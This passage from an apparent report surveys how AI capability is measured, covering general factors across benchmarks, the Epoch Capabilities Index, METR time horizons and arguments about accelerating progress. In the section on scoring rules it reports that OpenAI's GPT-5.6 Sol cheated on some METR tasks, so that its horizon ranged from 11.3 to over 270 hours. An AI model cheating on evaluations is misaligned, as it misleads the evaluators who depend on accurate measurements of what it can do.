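| Correlation between tests | Share with 2 tests | Share with 5 tests | Share with 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 40% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.73 | 87% | 78% | 75% |
| 0.84 | 92% | 87% | 85% |

The first component explains some of the variance even when the tests are unrelated, so the percentage it explains means little without the number of tests. A small sample of test-takers raises the percentage further, because some tests will correlate by chance.

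Factor analysis is a close relative that allows for error. It assumes that a standardised score z on test j is

$$z_j = w_jF + e_j,$$

where F is the test-taker's level on a common factor, w_j is the test's loading on that factor, and e_j is everything peculiar to the test, including errors of measurement. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, and the factor explains a share of the variance equal to the average squared loading. Principal component analysis has no error term. As Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, it therefore treats the quirks of individual benchmarks, such as an odd answer format, as if they were part of the shared ability.

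### The factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied these methods to a public collection of test results for 3,862 models. Many of the models were slight variants, so Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, whereas the average in people is typically 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across models, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

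Some of the difference comes from the tests. People get tired, so human tests are short and their scores contain more random error, which lowers correlations. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow, since nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU. The three that measured specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with each other, so they were almost the same test. A fairer comparison is with the verbal parts of a standard IQ test, which have an average correlation of 0.55 to 0.60 in people. The models' correlations are still higher, but the difference is smaller.

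Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence for two reasons. First, human general intelligence also shows up on spatial tests, and their battery had none. Second, a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the test-taker. A language model may have seen similar problems in training, in which case its score reflects achievement, as a school exam score does. They also found that the factor correlated with the number of parameters (r = 0.54), with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

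Later analyses used other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied principal component analysis to a much smaller set covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the same method on a more varied collection, including tests of operating a computer, understanding video and building factories in a game.

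| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% |

The figures in the last column come from different sets of tests, with the highest from the smallest set and the lowest from the most varied, so they don't show that models became more general and then less so. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from models with similar results, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

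Epoch AI found a second component, only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model does long tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 was among the lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, so the component probably reflects one company's priorities.

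### How release dates create a factor

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose developers improve each of two unrelated skills by 10 points a year. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model above the trend in one skill is no more likely to be above it in the other.

If release dates are spread evenly over T years, their variance is T²/12. The trend then adds 100T²/12 to the variance of each skill and the same amount to their covariance, while the scatter adds 25 to each variance only. The correlation is

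$$r = \frac{100T^2/12}{100T^2/12 + 25}.$$

| Spread of release dates | Correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.84 | 92% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 63% |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 54% |

A researcher who analyzed models released over four years would find a strong general factor, but among models with the same release date, a model's score on one skill gives no information about its score on the other.

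Real comparisons have the same problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates has a large effect on such figures. One benchmark in its analysis covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

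Krakauer tried to remove the effect of dates by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations from it. The lines accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. This procedure would reduce the correlation between the two skills in the example above to zero. In the real data, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others. Differences in spending could still explain this, since companies release small, cheap models and large, expensive ones in the same month.

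### Did the factor rise and fall?

Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed each one separately on four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

On this account, the general factor was strongest when every laboratory was scaling the same kind of model. It weakened as laboratories specialised, for example in code or long reasoning, and a second dimension began to separate models that search deeply from models that recall widely. Krakauer concludes that AI is spreading into more dimensions rather than converging on one general ability.

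The evidence for this decline is thin. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random to see how large a component chance could produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. This would happen more often with only four models, so the last figure in the table isn't evidence of anything. The proposed second dimension failed the same test in every period with enough models to run it.

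The fall between the two middle periods has better support, because both components are clearly larger than chance. Across all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain the fall, since models within a period came out at nearly the same time. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. With five unrelated skills that improve as in the example above, the first component would explain 40% of the variance over a year and 26% over six months. A difference of that size could therefore arise without any specialisation.

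Krakauer sees further signs of specialisation in what remains after subtracting the first component. The remainders had an average correlation of −0.24, which Krakauer attributes to trade-offs beneath the general factor. But the component gave all five benchmarks almost the same weight, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five numbers that add up to exactly zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Contest mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53), which suggests narrower abilities below the general one.

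### Latent abilities and compute

Factors can also replace loss as the intermediate step in two-stage forecasts of test scores from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using published scores for 77 models on seven benchmarks instead of training their own series of models. The first principal component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as mathematical and coding-related reasoning, and the third as programming.

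Within each family of models, such as Llama 2, the components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C. For a single ability s, the method can be written as

$$s = t\log_{10} C + v, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta s+\alpha)}}.$$

Each model family has its own constants t and v, and each test has its own β and α. Suppose two families both gain one unit of ability for each tenfold increase in compute, but v is 0.5 higher in the second. The second family then needs only 10^(−0.5), or about a third, as much compute as the first to reach any given ability. The method predicts the same scores for models of equal ability, whichever family they belong to. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were more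 accurate than those based on compute or parameter counts alone.

Kearns objects that such a component may be little more than a proxy for model size. Larger models are better at many tasks that otherwise have nothing in common, so size can create a factor just as release dates can. To test this, Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size. Size therefore accounts for some of the shared variance, but much of it remains.

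Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several latent abilities and these determine the scores, with an error term for each task. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the new model, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first analysis was a proxy for scale.

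The thesis's own comparison suggests that stretching the scores, rather than controlling for size, broke up the dominant factor. The new model stretches scores near the top and bottom of each scale to allow for S-shaped curves. With the stretching but without the control for size, the three factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with both. All three factors also remained correlated with size. In general, factor analysis can divide the same correlations among several factors in many equally accurate ways, so the largest factor's share partly reflects the analyst's choices.

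Kearns got firmer evidence from a prediction test, which left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the left-out scores of the best-performing fifth of models. The average squared error was 1.16 with the structured model, 1.47 with the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 with parameter count alone. The difference between the two ability-based methods was not statistically significant, but both did far better than parameter count. Scores on some tasks therefore help predict scores on others, beyond what parameter count can predict. Some of this predictive power may come from mundane skills, such as answering multiple-choice questions, since all 19 tasks used that format.

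### One scale for models and benchmarks

The best-known attempt to reduce AI performance to one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No single benchmark can cover the whole history of language models, because early models fail the hard ones and recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The index borrows a solution from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

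$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope. In this formula C_m is a number on the index, not an amount of compute. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

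Because the method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, it can use models tested on several benchmarks to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the easier one, model Y scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one, and model Z scores 50% on the harder one. By the formula, Y's capability is 10 points above X's, the harder benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above Y's capability, and Z's capability equals that difficulty. Z's capability is therefore 20 points above X's, although X and Z were not tested on the same benchmark.

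The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The comparison of X with Z works only if both benchmarks measure the same ability. If the easier one tested history and the harder one programming, Z might know no history, and the index would still place it 20 points above X. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) present the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so many comparisons are indirect, like the one between X and Z.

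One number per model often predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted values accounted for an average of 81% of the variance across models. A single number can't represent a model's special strengths, so they appear as prediction error. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that, for the same reason, a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being excellent in its own field.

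The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, but both still affect the scores. If developers improved 41 unrelated skills at a similar pace, one index could fit the results closely, so a good fit can't show that the index measures a single ability.

### The choice of models and tests

Correlations between benchmarks depend on which models are sampled. Including very weak models that fail every test raises the correlations among any set of tests, while comparing only the best models lowers them. The models also may not be independent. A public collection contains many adapted versions of the same few base models, so the 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's sample provide less evidence than 591 separately built models would.

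The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without adding information about the models. They also suspect that their collection overrepresents mathematics and reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) objects to averages more broadly, because a benchmark score depends on the questions as well as the system. A model that scores 79.8% on one mathematics benchmark may do much better or worse on another mathematics benchmark, and you can't tell from the average which problems it can solve.

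Developers also train models for the tests. A laboratory that collects practice material for every popular benchmark will raise all its scores together, even if training for one benchmark doesn't improve scores on the others. Epoch AI accepts that such training can make the index overestimate some models. Running its own evaluations can partly guard against developers who publish only their best results, but this doesn't help if the model was trained for those evaluations too. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general component predicts scores on an unusual test that developers have not prepared for, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

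Tests that are easy for people come closest to such a check. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology. In one, the test-taker has to find a token hidden in one of several boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. Ten recent models had scores ranging from 0 to 1 on the picture versions, although they could see a record of all their earlier moves. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, so its main difficulty was with the images, not the search.

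The models' overall results on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but on visual puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests, the correlation was only 0.09. Neither figure is precise, because there were only ten models. Still, we can't assume that a general factor from ordinary benchmarks covers every ability people would expect of a general intelligence.

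The disagreement is sharper when people and models share one scale. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, skilled people without specialist training score 22%, slightly below chance, and the best model scores about 95%. On abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, most people do almost perfectly, while many models score poorly, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore models every test-taker as having four abilities, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

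However, the four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions, so they are not a discovery about how models work. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and with so little data, repeated calculations produced different sets of axes. The calculations agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability and that new models in a series usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten calculations placed the human groups differently.

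Despite these objections, the correlations remain after Krakauer removes the trend over time and after Kearns removes the effect of size, and they hold between benchmarks of different categories. A model's results on some text benchmarks are a useful guide to its results on others, but a poor guide to its performance on tasks unlike any in the battery.

### Differences between models and mechanisms within them

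A factor describes how models differ from one another, and it can exist without any corresponding part or process inside a model. Identical copies of a perfectly general system would all get the same scores, so there would be no variance and therefore no factor. A group of weak systems could still show a very strong factor if some were slightly better than others on every benchmark.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical g, which summarises correlations, from the psychological g, a single capacity that supposedly causes them. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the statistical g can arise without the psychological one. Suppose there are thousands of small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests will be correlated because some skills appear in both. If the skills are equally important and each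 test uses a fraction q of them, the average correlation is about q. With q = 0.73, the tests would match the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found, even though the model has no general ability. In another theory, mutualism, separate abilities become correlated because each helps the others develop.

Thomson's account fits the view of Michaud and colleagues that language models learn many separate skills in order of frequency. A larger model would have more of the skills that any given test needs, so a general factor would appear even if each skill were learned independently.

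Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

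Researchers can tell the two worlds apart only by changing one ability and seeing what happens to the rest. The results so far depend on the kind of training. Learning to predict varied text improved models on a wide range of tasks they had not been specifically trained for, which favours the deep world. Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects much less reliably.

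If the correlation between benchmarks is contingent on developers training models on each skill, scores could keep rising together for as long as developers could pay for that training. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this strategy, but developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. A higher score on the general factor would then be no reason to expect a model to have an ability that nobody had trained.

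## Growth of capability over time

Forecasters study how much better models get each year and whether the pace is increasing.

### From an exponent to a yearly rate

A scaling exponent gives a yearly rate of improvement only when combined with the yearly growth of compute. If excess loss falls as C^(−g), where C is compute, and compute grows by a factor G each year, then excess loss changes by a factor of G^(−g) each year. With g = 1/6 and compute growing fourfold each year, that factor is 0.79, so excess loss falls by 21% a year.

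Better algorithms act like extra compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If those savings triple each year, the rate Ord cites, effective compute grows 12-fold and excess loss falls by 34% a year. Taking logarithms separates the parts:

$$-\Delta \ln(L-E) = g\,(\ln G_{compute} + \ln G_{algorithms}).$$

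Growth in compute depends in turn on growth in spending and in how much compute a dollar buys.

| Case | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Exponent | Yearly fall in excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow | 4× | 3× | 1/6 | 34% |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 3× | 1/6 | 17% |
| Algorithms stop improving | 4× | 1× | 1/6 | 21% |
| Smaller exponent | 4× | 3× | 1/10 | 22% |

The last two cases are hard to tell apart from yearly losses alone. A slowdown over time might come from a smaller budget or a shortage of new ideas, even if the scaling law is unchanged.

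### METR's time horizons

Few people care about loss itself, so the best-known growth rate uses tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate, which one can write as

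$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because P is one half when t = h. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The first four rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

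| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen because the suite has few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable.

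In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

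### What changes the slope

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, based on the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates.

| Fit begins | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 2.5 years |
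| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.7 years |

The longest doubling time in the table corresponds to 3.6-fold growth a year, and the shortest to 17-fold. The two estimates in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.

Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look faster. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The growth fits also covered somewhat different sets of models.

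The success threshold mostly affects the length of the measured horizon and has little effect on its growth rate. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so if β is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at the two thresholds.

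Scoring rules can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) warned that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated certain runs, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains were those in which the model cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours when these runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. At 131 days per doubling, that gap equals about 20 months of progress.

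The human times are uncertain too. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, each horizon is wrong by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR used stronger professionals for harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

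Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved steadily would seem to speed up while its time horizon passed through this range.

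### Exponential or faster

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

Faster-than-exponential growth can also be milder. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Steady four-month doublings would give about a thousandfold increase over the same period. After one year, however, the exponential curve would have risen 8-fold and the faster one about 11-fold. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12, so one year of data would not be enough to distinguish the two curves.

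*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5, released that August, reached 25 minutes. In the same month, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but by less than the curve predicted.

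The argument that time horizons will eventually explode depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the log-odds of success are a − b log₂ t, where t is task length in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2^(a/b). If a = 4, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 raises the horizon from 16 minutes to 256, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 65,536 minutes. At b = 0, extra length no longer makes a task harder, and the horizon is infinite. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses extrapolating b, but its author calls the trend noisy and prefers to extrapolate the horizon directly.

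A one-time increase in the growth rate would also explain the recent speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, because developers can multiply a small part of their budget much faster than the whole. On this account, the data show two periods of exponential growth, the second faster than the first but not necessarily accelerating.

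### The problem of units

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, questions whether "exponential" describes AI at all. Claiming that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, on which a one-unit step always means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but no measure of AI capability has been shown to be one.

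The table below shows the same hypothetical history on three scales. The index uses the same logistic form as Epoch AI's index. The benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 140 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 2 | 150 | 16 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 160 | 64 hours | 95% |

Progress is steady on the index, accelerating in hours and slowing on the benchmark. If x is the index and y = f(x) is another measure, then

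$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = f''(x)\left(\frac{dx}{dt}\right)^2 + f'(x)\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}.$$

When x rises in a straight line, the last term is zero, and the curvature of f alone determines whether y accelerates.

METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch AI's, but it uses the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. By the essay's estimate, each additional 6 percentage points of success on METR's suite corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. The essay suggests that steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon, which is measured in human hours, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty.

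Treating hours literally as units of capability has odd consequences. The essay gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the gain of 426 minutes would be larger than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At the 80% threshold, the same step would be only 40% as large as all earlier progress.

A sudden bend in the trend is harder to dismiss, because a smooth change of scale can't create or remove one. Both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons bend upward around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But what each scale measures may also change at that point. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, while most of the longer ones require many actions in a row. Small gains in reliability per action turn into large gains on long tasks, so models could appear to speed up as they moved from one kind to the other. Epoch AI's index also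 gained many reasoning benchmarks from 2024 on, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a change, shows no acceleration. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, but it means the two bends may not be independent confirmation of each other.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's data on perplexity (the exponential of loss) break from their earlier trend, while two capability indices do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. If so, relabelling the axis would not reconcile the curves, because the indices also depend on this ability, which loss does not measure.

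### Forecasts that need no natural unit

The best reply to the essay is that many forecasts don't need an interval scale. For example, the date when a model first completes half of METR's 40-hour tasks is the same whether its time horizon is measured in hours, in log hours, or on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order.

The choice of scale still affects the extrapolation. In the table above, the horizon rises from 4 to 16 hours between years 1 and 2. A straight line through the logarithms reaches 64 hours in year 3, while a straight line through the hours reaches it in year 6. Because both methods predict when the horizon will reach a given length, researchers can use past results to test which works better without defining a unit of intelligence.

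In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast of this kind that anyone could check. The median was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is near the top of the forecast's range.

Concrete tasks in a test suite may still differ from the work people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons that forecasters infer from Epoch AI's index with horizons from work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

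Part of such a gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam also discusses. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of real tasks because they lack necessary information. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With β = 0.8, this alone shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.7, and if 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could reach the threshold. Impossible tasks would not affect comparisons between models on the same work, but they make the ratio to a benchmark horizon hard to interpret.

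### Naam's argument against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. A simple model uses a power law. Let K be the total research effort so far and S the efficiency of AI software, with S = K^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, effort per month is proportional to S, so

$$\frac{dK}{dt} \propto K^r.$$

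If r is below 1, diminishing returns make growth slower than exponential. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the solution to the equation reaches infinity in finite time, although some physical limit would stop the growth first.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that today's loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts r, which is 1 for a self-sustaining loop, between 0.1 and 0.2. If r is 0.15, doubling research effort improves software by 11%. An 11% increase in effort then improves it by only 1.6%, and the effect soon dies out. Naam attributes the weakness to sharply diminishing returns, the growing resources needed to keep up the pace, and ideas that get harder to find, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated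 AI.

Fits of this kind need a justification for the scale on which capability is measured. The essay on units lists returns to scale among the questions that an ordinal measure can't answer, and that objection applies here. Suppose doubling research effort moves a model from 150 to 160 on the index in the table above. Capability rises by 7% on the index, for an exponent of 0.09, but quadruples when measured by time horizon, for an exponent of 2. The predicted outcome is therefore a fizzle if r is taken from the index and an explosion if it is taken from the time horizon.

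There is a way around this. Call the capability measure x. The strength of the loop is the product of two elasticities, which are percentage changes in one quantity per 1% change in another:

$$r = \frac{d\ln x}{d\ln K}\times\frac{d\ln(\text{new effort})}{d\ln x}.$$

Changing the scale of x multiplies one factor and divides the other by the same amount, so r stays the same. The objection therefore doesn't affect Naam's conclusion, or the opposite one, if both factors use the same measure. The argument fails if someone takes diminishing returns from a benchmark and assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the score. The hard part is measuring how much more research a better model gets done.

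### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* compared the growth of Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index before and after October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since then, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

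Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, calculates what this implies about labour. Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times as fast. Ord's figures of 4× for compute and 3× for algorithms would give about 3.3 times, measured in logarithms. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the 2 to 3 range, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settles on about 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the increase would be the cube of the range, or 8 to 27 times.

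Whether the growth rate doubled depends on how the data are fitted. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. Saying that growth is twice as fast also assumes that an index point means the same at both ends of the scale.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the view that a fixed supply of compute blocks any large gain, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

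### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

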